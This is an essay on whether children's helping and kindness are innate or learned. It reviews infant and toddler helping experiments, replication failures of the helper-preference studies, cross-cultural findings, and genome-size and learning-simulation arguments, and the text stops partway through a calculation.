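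Researchers have also tried to measure the motive more directly by recording children's pupils, which widen when a child is aroused. Two-year-olds' pupils widened when an adult failed to reach an object, and the arousal subsided once the adult got it, whether the child or a bystander had fetched it. Warneken infers that children care about the other person's goal and not about being the one who helps. This counts against the idea that they hand things back only to get company. But a child who dislikes seeing an action left unfinished would presumably react the same way. Carpendale and Wallbridge (2023) deny in *From action to ethics* that any morality is inborn, and they list this result among those that only appear to conflict with their view.

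Warneken also considers three evolutionary explanations of why children begin to help so early. Helping might be a side effect of other abilities, such as reading intentions. Children might help to charm adults into looking after them, as the psychologist Karen Wynn has suggested. Or their help might have been useful to families throughout human history, which is the explanation he favours. Human mothers have their children close together, and the children stay dependent for a long time, so in societies that produce their own food, children start to contribute before they can support themselves. In some of these societies, three-year-olds haul water or carry messages. Maya parents would have to double their workload if their children and adolescents didn't contribute.

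The charm explanation is weak, since toddlers also help other children and don't seem to care whether anyone is watching. The family explanation is plausible, but it supports only the claim that helping is an adaptation, and adaptations can be learned, as ospreys learn to fish. It may even suggest that helping is learned, because if parents depended on their children's work, they had good reason to teach them to do it.

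### Do infants prefer helpers?

Infants can do little to help anyone in their first year, so researchers studying that age tested whom infants prefer. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the first such study in 2007. Infants watched a wooden climber with large eyes try and fail to get up a steep hill. Sometimes a second character, the Helper, pushed it up from behind, and sometimes a third, the Hinderer, pushed it down. When an experimenter held out the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the Helper.

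Even if the result is sound, it is not evidence that infants are kind, because an entirely selfish creature would also benefit from staying close to helpers. The preference might be an early ingredient of kindness as a value, since it involves responding differently to someone else being helped or harmed, but an infant can have it without any wish to help.

Damian Scarf and his colleagues doubted that the infants were judging the characters. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, they pointed out that the climber bounced up and down after it reached the top, and that infants might like whichever character they connect with the bouncing. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the Hinderer.

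Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested whether infants' preference for Helpers came from the bouncing or from a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. The climber's gaze towards the top of the hill drove the preference, which makes sense if infants need to see that the climber wants to get there. This is a good answer to the bouncing explanation, but it also means that the effect depends on rather fine details of the puppets.

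Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, used a different puppet show, in which the protagonist tries to open a box. In the original experiment with this show, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the Helper. Salvadori and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with different experimenters, and did not reproduce the result either time. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the hill show and took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the Helper, the number expected by chance.

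The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report results for 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, from 37 laboratories. Among infants who saw one character help the climber and another hinder it, 49% chose the Helper. In a comparison condition, one character pushed a lifeless object up the hill and another pushed it down, and 56% of infants chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

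Hamlin was the senior author of this replication, so it is hard to argue that the people running it wanted it to fail. Those who believe in the preference can still offer several replies. One is that the laboratories showed the infants a film, so that they all saw the same thing, and infants may respond differently to a film than to live puppets. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates* makes this point and quotes ManyBabies' founder, Michael Frank, who warns against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong, though he considers that possible.

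It seems to me a fairly likely possibility for the hill.

With hundreds of infants, a preference anywhere near as strong as the one in 2007 would almost certainly have been detected, so either the true effect is much smaller or it depends on conditions that nobody has identified.

The wider claim, that infants prefer helpers in some settings, has better support. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, cite meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as evidence of an overall preference. But the main one dates from 2018, before the large replication. In their own experiments, 141 infants watched recorded puppet shows at home over Zoom. A puppet lost its ball, and another puppet either gave it back or took it away. Infants looked longer at a puppet that had always returned the ball than at one that had always taken it.

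The preference was fragile even here. When a puppet behaved one way four times and then the other way once, infants favoured the more helpful puppet in one planned analysis but not in the others. When the one inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference. Parents and siblings are rarely as consistent as puppets, so it isn't clear how much an infant could use such a preference at home. According to the notes for *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an interview on the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory but not online.

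### Five-day-old infants

Six-month-old infants have been fed, comforted and played with since birth, so even a solid preference at that age could be learned. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested five-day-old infants instead. They showed the infants two looping films side by side, with grey balls as characters, and measured how long each infant looked at each film over two trials of up to a minute.

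In the first experiment, one ball approached another in one film and moved away from it in the other. In the second, a ball tried to climb a slope, and another ball pushed it up to the top or down to the bottom. Each experiment had a comparison group that saw the second ball make the same movements while the first ball lay inert. A third experiment showed the helping and hindering films to new infants.

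| What newborns saw | Infants | Looking at approach or helping | Looking at avoidance or hindering | Looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 18 | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 |
| Same, with one ball inert | 18 | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 |
| Helping and hindering | 18 | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 |
| Same, with one ball inert | 18 | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 18 | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 |

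Geraci and colleagues think it highly unlikely that these infants had already learned to tell helping from hindering, and this is hard to dispute. The result appeared in three separate groups, and the researchers registered their plan for the third experiment in advance. They had also hoped to repeat the inert-ball comparison, but Geraci changed universities and lost access to newborns.

The comparison groups are the reason to think newborns responded to something social, but they don't fully support that conclusion. In the first trial of the second experiment, the infants who saw an inert ball looked longer at the film in which it went down (22.8 seconds against 12.9), so the plain movements were not neutral. Making a ball inert also removes both its apparent wish to climb and any match between the directions in which the two balls move. Both balls go up in the helping film, while in the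 hindering film one heads up and the other pushes it down. Newborns might like to watch things that move in the same direction. Geraci and colleagues raise a version of this possibility when they write that infants may favour characters who align themselves with others and may not be judging anyone's goodness.

Longer looking is also an ambiguous measure. In the ball experiments with eleven-month-olds, Woo and colleagues treated longer looking at a puppet as a sign of preference, but they also checked whether infants looked longer after a puppet changed its behavior, which would have been a sign of surprise. A newborn who looks longer at helping may like it or may find it easier to follow.

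Hamlin told the University of British Columbia's *Kindness counts* that the finding "could be telling us something really important about human nature". If other laboratories confirm it, newborns can distinguish two kinds of interaction without having had much chance to learn the difference, and that ability would be innate in the sense of unlearned. But looking at a film is very different from picking up somebody's spoon, which infants don't do for about another year.

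### What families do in that year

Dahl, who co-wrote the paper with Paulus, studied that period by observing infants of 11 to 25 months at home with their families. Helping there usually looks different from helping in a laboratory, where the experimenter keeps quiet so as not to influence the child. A parent at home might ask for a sock, hold out a hand, and praise the child for bringing it. Psychologists call this support *scaffolding*, and in *How, not whether* (2018) Dahl reports that families provide it from the first year of life.

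Parents could be scaffolding a behaviour that would have developed anyway. Dahl and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2017 as *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants*. They gave infants aged 13 to 18 months simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of the infants. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped about twice as often as the others, and they continued to help more after the encouragement stopped. Older infants helped just as much without encouragement as with it.

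The age difference may explain why this result does not conflict with Warneken's. He and Tomasello tested whether praise increases helping at 20 months, when encouragement no longer mattered in Dahl's experiment. A researcher's conclusion about whether praise affects helping would therefore depend on whether they tested only 20-month-olds or only 13-month-olds, for whom it would appear to matter a lot.

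Adults can also influence infants by example. In *Modeling Prosocial Behavior Increases Helping in 16-Month-Olds* (2019), Schuhmacher, Köster and Kärtner found that infants who had watched one adult help another were somewhat readier to help an unfamiliar experimenter, though in the first of the two studies this held in only one of two tasks. A 2026 longitudinal study by Christner and colleagues suggests that examples at home may have a narrower effect, since mothers' modelling was linked to how much children helped their mothers but not to how much they helped a stranger. If modelling instilled a general concern for people, it should have been linked to helping the stranger too. The children may have learned something more specific, such as how they and their mothers treat each other. Shared genes could also explain the link between mothers' modelling and children's helping, but not the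 results of experiments that assign infants to groups at random.

Some of the influence comes from the experiment itself. Most studies of infant helping begin with a warm-up in which the infant and the experimenter pass objects back and forth. Paulus cites work by Barragan and Dweck in which infants helped far less without this kind of interaction. So when a toddler hands a peg to a stranger, the two have usually just spent a few minutes handing things to each other. The helping is still real, but the word "spontaneous" applies only to the seconds before the child acts, not to the warm-up.

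### Uganda and Britain

If helping depends on what families do, it should vary between places where families do different things. *Helping Infants to Help* (Vreden, Köster and colleagues, 2026) compared 273 infants from a farming area in rural Uganda, a Ugandan city, and a small British city with its surrounding towns. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother asked hers to put three objects in a box. An experimenter also tested the infants at 16 and 22 months by dropping cups and a bottle, then reaching for them without asking for help. The experimenter did not thank infants for returning the objects.

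Some of the mothers insistently repeated the request in a serious voice. Others pleaded or gave reasons ("Please bring the cup so we can drink!").

| | Rural Uganda | Urban Uganda | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants at sixteen months | 49 | 162 | 62 |
| Mothers' insistence | Highest | In between | Lowest |
| Mothers who pleaded or explained | 31% | 14% | 98% |
| Infants' helping when their mothers asked | Lower | Lower | Highest |
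| Infants' unprompted helping of the experimenter | Highest | Lower | Lower |

In all three places, infants with more insistent mothers helped more, both on request and unprompted. Pleading and explaining made no detectable difference in Britain, the only place where enough mothers used them for Vreden and colleagues to check. An earlier study of toddlers found that unprompted helping was associated with insistence in rural Brazil and with reasoning in urban Germany, so it's not clear that one style works everywhere.

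The odds that an infant helped the experimenter on a given occasion were about 3.7 times as high in rural Uganda as in Britain. They were about three times as high at 22 months as at 16, so the difference between the two places was at least as large as the difference between the two ages.

Mothers' insistence alone does not explain the differences between places. British mothers insisted least, yet their infants were the most helpful when their mothers asked them, perhaps because putting things in a box is a familiar game in British homes. Within each place, it is uncertain whether insistence makes infants more helpful, because a mother may insist more with a child who responds to it. The urban Ugandan infants did their tasks in a primary school and the other infants did theirs at home, which may have affected how freely they moved about. Vreden and colleagues did not preregister their analyses.

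According to Vreden and colleagues, an earlier comparison found that over 85% of mothers in rural Uganda expected their eighteen-month-olds to help in everyday life, compared with 35% of English mothers. British mothers reported a greater variety of ways of getting their infants to help, but Ugandan infants helped more. Infants may learn more from living in a household where everyone assumes that children help than from deliberate encouragement, and questionnaires about encouragement would not measure this.

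*A Cross-Cultural Comparison of the Development of Prosocial Behaviour in Infancy* (Buryn-Weitzel, 2022) also tested whether infants would share. At eighteen months, Ugandan infants were more likely than British infants to help an adult but equally likely to give an adult a toy, although mothers in the two countries had raised them differently with regard to both helping and sharing. Buryn-Weitzel suggests that early sharing may be relatively unaffected by these differences. Another possibility is that infants in both countries get plenty of practice at handing over toys, however much their mothers deliberately encourage it.

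In her study, whether the adult was the infant's mother or an experimenter made no apparent difference. This fits poorly with Christner's result, although an infant can learn to help its mother and to help strangers separately and still be equally likely to do either.

The contrast between sharing and helping fits Dunfield's argument in *A construct divided* (2014) that helping, sharing and comforting begin at different ages, and that a child who does a lot of one doesn't necessarily do much of the others. Dunfield attributes this to the different problems a child has to recognise: that somebody can't do something (helping), lacks something (sharing) or is upset (comforting). If so, evidence about one kind of prosocial act can't settle where the others come from.

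Warneken cites a different cross-cultural finding, that children in Canada, India and Peru all began to help as toddlers, at about the same age as children in Germany and the United States. He takes this as tentative support for a general human capacity that emerges early. The finding is compatible with the Ugandan results, because a behaviour can first appear at a similar age everywhere while its frequency varies a good deal. But a similar starting age doesn't rule out learning, since infants in all these countries receive help long before they give any.

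### From joining in to caring

The psychologist Celia Brownell thinks helping begins when one-year-olds join in chores such as sweeping the floor. In *Happily Unhelpful*, Hammond and Brownell (2018) surveyed over 500 families with children aged one to four about nine household chores. Most parents said their children's participation was at times unhelpful. The children took part cheerfully but made the work take longer. Parents attributed various motives to them, which changed as the children got older.

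In *The Social Origins of Human Prosociality*, Brownell and Dahl argue that infants first help in their first year by joining in what others are doing, without intending to benefit anyone. Over the second year, children act more independently and increasingly mean to help. On this account, an infant who puts laundry in a basket is at first just taking part in what the people around it are doing, and later does the same thing to help someone.

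Dahl and Paulus divide the development of helping into four phases. Infants first enjoy interacting with people. Early in the second year, they start to prefer that other people's actions succeed. Towards the end of that year, most show concern when someone is distressed and try to relieve the distress. The belief that people ought to help comes last. On this account, kindness in the sense of concern starts several months after helping.

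Part of the evidence for the view that concern for others develops after helping is that infants rarely try to comfort anyone early in the second year. Eighteen-month-olds helped a sad-looking experimenter no more than one with a neutral expression. Infants also help inanimate agents, and can hardly be doing so out of concern for the agents' welfare. Infants who help a lot are not usually the ones who respond most to distress.

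None of this proves that toddlers lack concern for others. Warneken thinks that much practical helping has little to do with empathy, and treats the two as separate from early on. A toddler may be concerned about a sad adult but not know how to help, because cheering someone up is harder than passing them a peg. Geraci and colleagues cite a study in which infants as young as three months showed concern for others in distress, and this concern predicted how prosocial they were later. If that is right, concern appears well before the end of the second year. Dahl and Paulus would probably ask whether a three-month-old is concerned for the other person or merely upset by them, which is very hard to test at that age.

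A study would strongly support Brownell's order if it followed the same infants from their first chores to their first attempts at comforting and showed that joining in led to concern. Participation comes first, which is compatible with this but doesn't show that it leads to concern, since the two may simply develop at different speeds.

### Could either camp have lost?

Defenders of a natural tendency have kept their position after every result that seemed to count against it. Encouragement doubled helping in young infants, but that is consistent with Warneken's earlier statement that socialisation probably builds on biological predispositions. So is the gap between Ugandan and British infants. The ManyBabies result counts against Paul Bloom's view that babies have a rudimentary moral sense "from the very start of life", but that view can still be defended if the film was at fault or if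 newborns' looking is better evidence.

The other camp is in much the same position. Carpendale and Wallbridge hold that infants cannot be born knowing about morality or anything else. The newborns who looked longer at helping seem to contradict this, but Carpendale and Wallbridge also say that infants are born with abilities to act and react, so they can describe the newborns as attracted to a kind of movement and deny that this is knowledge. They treat the rest of the evidence similarly. A toddler who helps without praise or prompting has had a year of affectionate exchanges with other people, and on their view, caring is part of those exchanges from the start.

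Researchers sometimes derive a risky prediction from the word "innate". *Better Language — Faster Helper* considers the idea that if helping is innate, it should appear whatever environment a child grows up in. Of 100 toddlers who lived with their families, 89 helped an adult who had dropped a spoon. The 11 who did not were younger (about 21 months on average, against 27) and had weaker language for their age. A nativist can attribute this to maturation, while someone who favours social origins can point out that children learn language through conversation. The study also included toddlers in institutions, who matter more for the prediction because their early care differs so much from family life. But even if these children helped less, the result would count only against people who use "innate" to mean that a trait develops in any environment, which Warneken's term "predisposition" does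 not imply.

Dahl's experiment on encouragement refutes the claim that experience with other people makes no difference to early helping. The reward experiment counts heavily against the claim that toddlers help only for what they get in return. Both experiments succeeded because the researchers picked one experience, gave it to some infants and withheld it from others. Neither result depended on the distinction between innate and learned helping.

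The dichotomy between innate and learned helped motivate research. Researchers probably wouldn't have shown films of grey balls in a maternity ward if they hadn't cared whether morality is inborn. The dichotomy was less helpful when they drew conclusions, because it led them to treat evidence about two different questions as conflicting. Warneken's experiments mostly concern what moves a toddler to help now, while Dahl's concern how the toddler got to that point. Tinbergen, whom Warneken cites for the distinction between how a behaviour works and what it is for, listed how a behaviour develops as a separate question.

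Dahl proposes asking how other people contribute to the development of helping, rather than whether they do. He wants to avoid choosing between socialisation and biology, and to look beyond teaching and rewards to things like requests, games and how parents respond when an infant takes the initiative. This is sound advice about where to look, since no infant survives without other people and the general question of whether they contribute has an obvious answer.

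It is still useful, however, to ask whether a particular factor contributes to helping. Dahl's own experiment did this for encouragement, which increased helping at thirteen months but not at seventeen. If he had asked only how encouragement works, he might have missed that its effect disappeared with age.

His slogan also covers only half of the process. Dahl and Brownell say the influence runs both ways, since infants start many of the exchanges that shape them. Carpendale and Wallbridge quote the psychologist Harriet Rheingold, who studied toddlers' helping in 1982 and thought that infants' "interest in people and their activities" underlies it. Parents can build a great deal on that interest, and their attention no doubt strengthens it, but they have nothing to build on until the baby responds in some way to a face or a voice.

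## Is "what is specified before experience?" a better question?

If parents build on an interest in people that a baby already has, we can ask what else the baby has before they start. In his 2004 book *The Birth of the Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus compared the mind to a book that starts as a first draft from nature, which experience then revises. He used "built-in" to mean "organized in advance of experience", not unchangeable.

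Other psychologists applied the phrase to morality. Haidt and Joseph (2022), in *La mente moral*, the Spanish translation of a 2007 chapter, call morality partly innate, by which they mean only that it is organised to some extent before experience. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, adopt Marcus's phrase as their definition of "innate", which lets them hold that morality is both innate and highly dependent on the environment. They think evolution has prepared people to learn values about at least five kinds of social problem, of which the closest to kindness concerns care and harm.

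They illustrate this preparation with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes. Some watched a video of an adult monkey reacting fearfully to a plastic snake, and became afraid of it after one viewing. Others saw an adult react fearfully to plastic flowers, which had no effect. So the monkeys had to learn the fear, but they were already disposed to learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers. Whether the fear counts as innate depends on which of these facts you consider. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, list fear of snakes among the abilities that a monkey has soon after birth, although these monkeys had only a readiness to acquire it.

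Graham and colleagues suspect that moral learning is similar. They think a child easily learns to want revenge from angry role models, but would probably not learn to love enemies from 20 years of Sunday stories about somebody who did. They may be right, but this comparison is much looser than the one with the monkeys, because the child sees the angry people in person and only hears about the person who loved enemies.

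The idea of something prior to experience is also far older than Marcus's book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theologian William Paley defined an instinct as a propensity "prior to experience and independent of instruction", and thought God had implanted it. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, wanted to reserve the word for definite knowledge that an animal has without teaching or experience. He excluded a general ability to imitate, which he thought might explain how birds build nests. If people have used Paley's formula for two centuries without settling the argument, asking what is specified before experience will help only when each word in the question has a clear meaning.

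### What an interactionist can accept

Perovic and Radenovic (2011) argue in *Fine-tuning nativism* that developmental systems theorists, who deny that genes alone specify anything, need not reject the question. Perovic and Radenovic divide development into two stages. Genes and environment first work together to build the machinery for learning, such as whatever equips a child to acquire language. This machinery then determines how the child responds to later surroundings and what the child learns from them. On this reading, nativists claim only that existing structure shapes the response to a later environment. An interactionist can accept that claim because it is compatible with genes and environment having built the structure together.

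Perovic and Radenovic made an earlier version of the argument in *Is Nativism In Psychology Reconcilable With The Parity Thesis in Biology?* (2008). They argued that Susan Oyama's parity thesis either adds nothing to what moderate interactionists already say or undermines any study of the abilities present at birth, which she does not intend.

The weak point in their account is the division into two stages, because building does not end before learning begins. Rat pups raised in foster litters were learning which strain to help while their brains were still growing. It is better to pick a particular later experience and ask what structure the animal already has when it occurs. For a rat's first encounter with a stranger, that structure may include its response to stress, which its mother's licking may have helped build.

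This reading also clarifies the usual definition of nativism. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes a nativist as someone who thinks certain knowledge is part of a person's initial state or develops from it without external input. Since no embryo develops without external input, the definition makes sense only if "external input" means input that could have supplied the knowledge.

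### How a small genome specifies a large brain

The word "specified" can mislead because it suggests that genes contain a description of the finished trait. Genes code for proteins, and no protein amounts to a wish to help someone. Marcus raised a related problem in a short essay, *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine?* (2002). Humans have fewer than 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Neuron-based heredity and human evolution*. A millimetre-long worm has about as many, although it has 302 neurons and a human brain has about 86 billion.

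The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the size of the genome with the size of the brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, starts from a genome of about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits. He assumes about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To pick out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

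10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if no gene did anything else. The worm has only about 7,000 connections, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, so its genome could in effect contain a list of them.

*Lost in translation* uses a similar calculation to conclude that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everybody. That conclusion doesn't follow from the calculation alone, because a structure can be much larger than the rule that produces it. In Zador's example, a nervous system wired like a grid needs only the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. That rule is the same length for a hundred neurons as for a billion. The size of the genome limits how many different brains genomes could specify, but not how big or intricate any one of them could be. Anything in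 an adult brain that doesn't follow from the genome's rules must come from experience, other features of the environment or chance.

Shuvaev and colleagues simulated this kind of compression by using a small network as an artificial genome. The network takes the labels of two neurons and produces the strength of the connection between them. The resulting circuits took orders of magnitude less information to specify and still performed their tasks fairly well. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), compressed networks did as well on two tasks as networks trained directly. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) describes a compact genome that grows a network, which then adjusts its own connections in use. The grown networks were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones, although the two kinds also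 differed in how their connection strengths were distributed. These simulations show that a small genome can specify more than simple behaviour, although the tasks were far simpler than working out why somebody is crying.

A genome also need not contain information that every child gets from the world anyway. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued that natural selection can rely on regular features of the environment. All children encounter solid objects that fall when dropped, so the genes for building a brain that understands objects can leave out much of the physics.

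Kindness could work in the same way. Every infant who survives has been fed and held by somebody, so children could learn from being comforted, for example, that crying people want comfort. Such a lesson need not be specified before experience, and a change in how adults treat infants could remove it without changing any gene.

### Before what?

Birth is a poor dividing line between innate and learned, because a newborn has already heard muffled voices in the womb. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a finding that newborns can distinguish speech from closely matched artificial sounds. He considers this good evidence for built-in structure because the details that distinguish them probably don't reach the womb. His argument depends on which sounds the fetus hears, so it would be the same if babies were born a month later.

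The same goes for Geraci's five-day-old infants. They had been fed and held many times, but had probably rarely, if ever, watched one agent help another. If the finding holds up, their preference for looking at helping is specified before they have experience of watching it.

The brain is also active before it receives much input from the senses. Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, and they receive no signals from eyes, ears or skin. *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* (van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues, 2025) recorded neural activity in human and mouse organoids. The neurons fired in bursts that typically lasted a few hundred milliseconds. In eight human organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons took part in every burst, and these neurons tended to fire in the same order each time. Slices of newborn mouse brain showed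 similar sequences.

Mouse neurons that researchers had separated and grown in a flat layer did not produce the sequences. The separated cells still had their genes, so genes alone were not enough. Van der Molen and colleagues attribute the sequences to an architecture that forms as the tissue develops. A starting state therefore includes how cells are arranged, as a developmental systems theorist would expect.

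UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions*, goes much further than the study and describes the instructions as being about how to navigate and interact with the world. The recordings show an order in the firing, but not that it represents anything. The study supports only the claim that some organised activity comes before sensory experience, which is very different from a preference for helping.

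Unlearned traits can appear late, so "before experience" can't mean "early" either. Beards, for example, appear more than a decade after birth without any learning. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, accepts that some unlearned knowledge may also arrive late, through maturation, but he leaves such cases aside because they are extremely hard to separate from learning. One of his examples is that the age at which girls have their first period is associated with whether their father lives at home, so even the timing of physical maturation can vary with family life.

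Suppose people become more responsive to infants' cries at puberty or when they have a child. The change could be specified before any experience of looking after a baby. A study of toddlers could not rule this out, because even a five-year-old would show no sign of the change yet.

### Which experience?

Food can change how an animal develops without teaching it anything, and apparently so can a mother's licking. If "experience" includes such influences, almost nothing is specified before it. If it covers only instruction, a child who works something out alone counts as having had no relevant experience.

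So a researcher should name the experience and, if possible, say how it acts. Zador describes an unusually clear example in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so their burrowing is specified before any experience of the mother that raises them. Fostering had the opposite result in Ben-Ami Bartal's rats, which as adults freed strangers of the strain that had raised them. This difference can easily be described without calling either behaviour innate.

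### A disposition that evolved for something else

In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz raises a problem that careful definitions of "before" and "experience" do not solve. He argues that morality is a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes, and he calls a psychological trait innate only if it is produced by mechanisms dedicated to it. Such a trait may be very flexible. A starling can learn many songs, but it does so with an ability that evolved for learning songs.

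He contrasts this with two animal performances. B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to play toy pianos, and they learned to do it through a general capacity to repeat rewarded actions. In a flea circus, fleas seem to play catch because the trainer has coated the ball with a chemical they dislike, so each flea knocks it away. Fleas evolved to avoid such chemicals, but not to play catch.

Prinz thinks our distress at other people's suffering may be like the fleas' aversion. A scream is evidence of danger nearby, so people find it stressful, just as they would the sight of a bear. He also doubts that there is a universal rule against harm, since societies have permitted war, wife-beating and headhunting, and a rule that allows harm whenever there is a reason for it forbids very little.

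Graham and colleagues argue that if the same ideas turn up in most cultures, we can infer a common "first draft" of morality. A good objection is that most cultures also have fire, clothing and marriage. Prinz points out that people everywhere face many of the same problems with the same abilities, and may arrive at the same solutions.

His objection is weaker against the idea that concern is specified, because he half accepts that idea. He suspects that humans are biologically prone to enjoy company and care about each other, and that rules against harm grow out of this. So he rejects inborn moral values but accepts something close to an inborn tendency to feel concern. For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether this tendency evolved for the sake of kindness, just as a flea trainer has to know what fleas dislike but not why they evolved to dislike it.

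The evolutionary function of a response may still be a clue to what triggers it and what ends it. If another child's crying works as an alarm, a toddler can end the discomfort by leaving the room. If the discomfort lasts until the other child is all right, leaving won't help, and the toddler has a reason to do something about the crying. Researchers could make leaving easy and see which toddlers stay. They would learn more about the toddlers' concern from this than from the response's evolutionary history.

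### Four inputs to development

With the words pinned down, the question can take the form of a function:

outcome = development(starting state, learning rule, training signals, experience)

The *starting state* is the body and brain as they are before the experience in question, however genes and environment produced them. The *learning rule* determines how the brain changes in response to what happens. *Training signals* are the rewards and errors that drive this learning, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases his theory of human motives on signals like these. *Experience* is whatever experience the researcher has named. Something is specified before experience if one or more of the first three inputs fix it.

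Marcus proposed a similar formula for humans and machines:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. Marcus used the formula to challenge DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 program for playing Go, had started from a blank slate. Its programmers had built in the rules of the game, a procedure for searching through possible moves, and a way of exploiting the symmetry of the board. They left out this last feature for chess, where it would not have helped. Marcus adds that no learner can start with nothing, because any learning algorithm favours some generalisations over others.

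His formula has no separate term for training signals, and kindness is a good reason to add one. Marcus considers DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero, but its programmers still rewarded it for scoring points. If they had rewarded it for low scores, the same algorithm would have learned to play badly. Similarly, two children who learn equally well and have equally loving families might turn out very differently if one enjoyed other people's relief and the other enjoyed their distress.

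The function lets researchers ask which changes to one input would eliminate kindness while the other inputs stay within a stated range. A hypothetical girl, for example, can tell when somebody is upset. She repeats whatever has brought her a reward, and she finds it rewarding when somebody else's distress ends. The people she lives with sometimes get upset, and she can sometimes cheer them up. By the age of three, she often comforts people.

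| Change to one input | Does she still learn to comfort people? |
|---|---|
| Starting state: she cannot tell when somebody is upset | No |
| Learning rule: rewards have no effect on what she does later | No |
| Training signal: the end of another person's distress brings no reward | No |
| Training signal: another person's distress is itself rewarding | No, she learns to upset people |
| Training signal: it is rewarding just to stop noticing distress | Less often, because she can walk away |
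| Experience: nothing she does ever cheers anybody up | No |
| Experience: nobody praises her | Yes |
| Experience: her family speaks another language | Yes |

Each of the four inputs is necessary, as interactionists say. But the table shows that she doesn't need praise, and that changing what she finds rewarding can make her cruel instead of comforting. In James Woodward's distinction between a switch and a tuning dial, the ability to learn is like a switch, while the training signal is like a dial because changing it alters what she learns.

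The stated range matters too. Suppose this girl also enjoyed praise and her parents praised her for comforting people. She would still comfort people without the praise, since she enjoys ending distress, and she might still do it without that enjoyment, because of the praise. A researcher who removed one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. When one input can stand in for another, they have to be changed together.

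The table covers comforting as behaviour. Kindness as a value would need another table, and probably other experiences to put in it.

### When it pays to leave something to learning

Two simulations show why evolution might specify part of a trait and leave the rest open. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan (1987), describes one of them. Each simulated organism had a brain with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 on-off combinations was useful. Each connection had a gene that fixed it on, fixed it off or left it open to learning. An organism had up to 1,000 guesses at the open settings and stopped if it found the useful combination. Its offspring inherited its genes but not what it had learned.

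An organism's chance of reproducing was proportional to

1 + 19n/1000

where *n* is the number of tries it had left when it succeeded. One that was born with everything right scored 20, and one that never succeeded scored 1.

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections would have done no better than one with none, so natural selection could not have favored any organism until chance produced a perfect one. With learning, having some connections correct from the start helped. An organism with no wrong settings and ten left open to learning had a 62% chance of finding the correct settings in 1,000 tries, while one with only nine open had an 86% chance. Over the generations, the wrong settings died out and correct ones spread.

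But many connections stayed open. With four left to learn, an organism needed about 16 tries on average and scored about 19.7, so fixing the rest would gain it very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists in the 1890s tried to explain how acquired behaviour could appear to become hereditary although parents do not pass on their habits. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation shows one way this can happen, and why some connections may still be left to learning.

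We could list which connections such an organism's genes had fixed, even though we couldn't say whether its finished brain was innate or learned. This is a very crude model of kindness, because it assumes random guessing, which is not how toddlers learn, and a right answer that never changes.

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler trained artificial networks over many simulated lifetimes to see when learning is better than following a hard-wired habit in changing environments. The results depended on how uncertain the environment was, how complex the task was and how long the learner lived.

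A young animal can approach strangers or avoid them. In 30% of groups strangers are friendly and each approach gains it one point, while in the others each approach costs it one point. Avoiding strangers gains and costs nothing. If the animal needs *k* approaches to find out what its group is like, and will have *T* chances in its life, a policy of learning earns on average

0.3T − 0.7k

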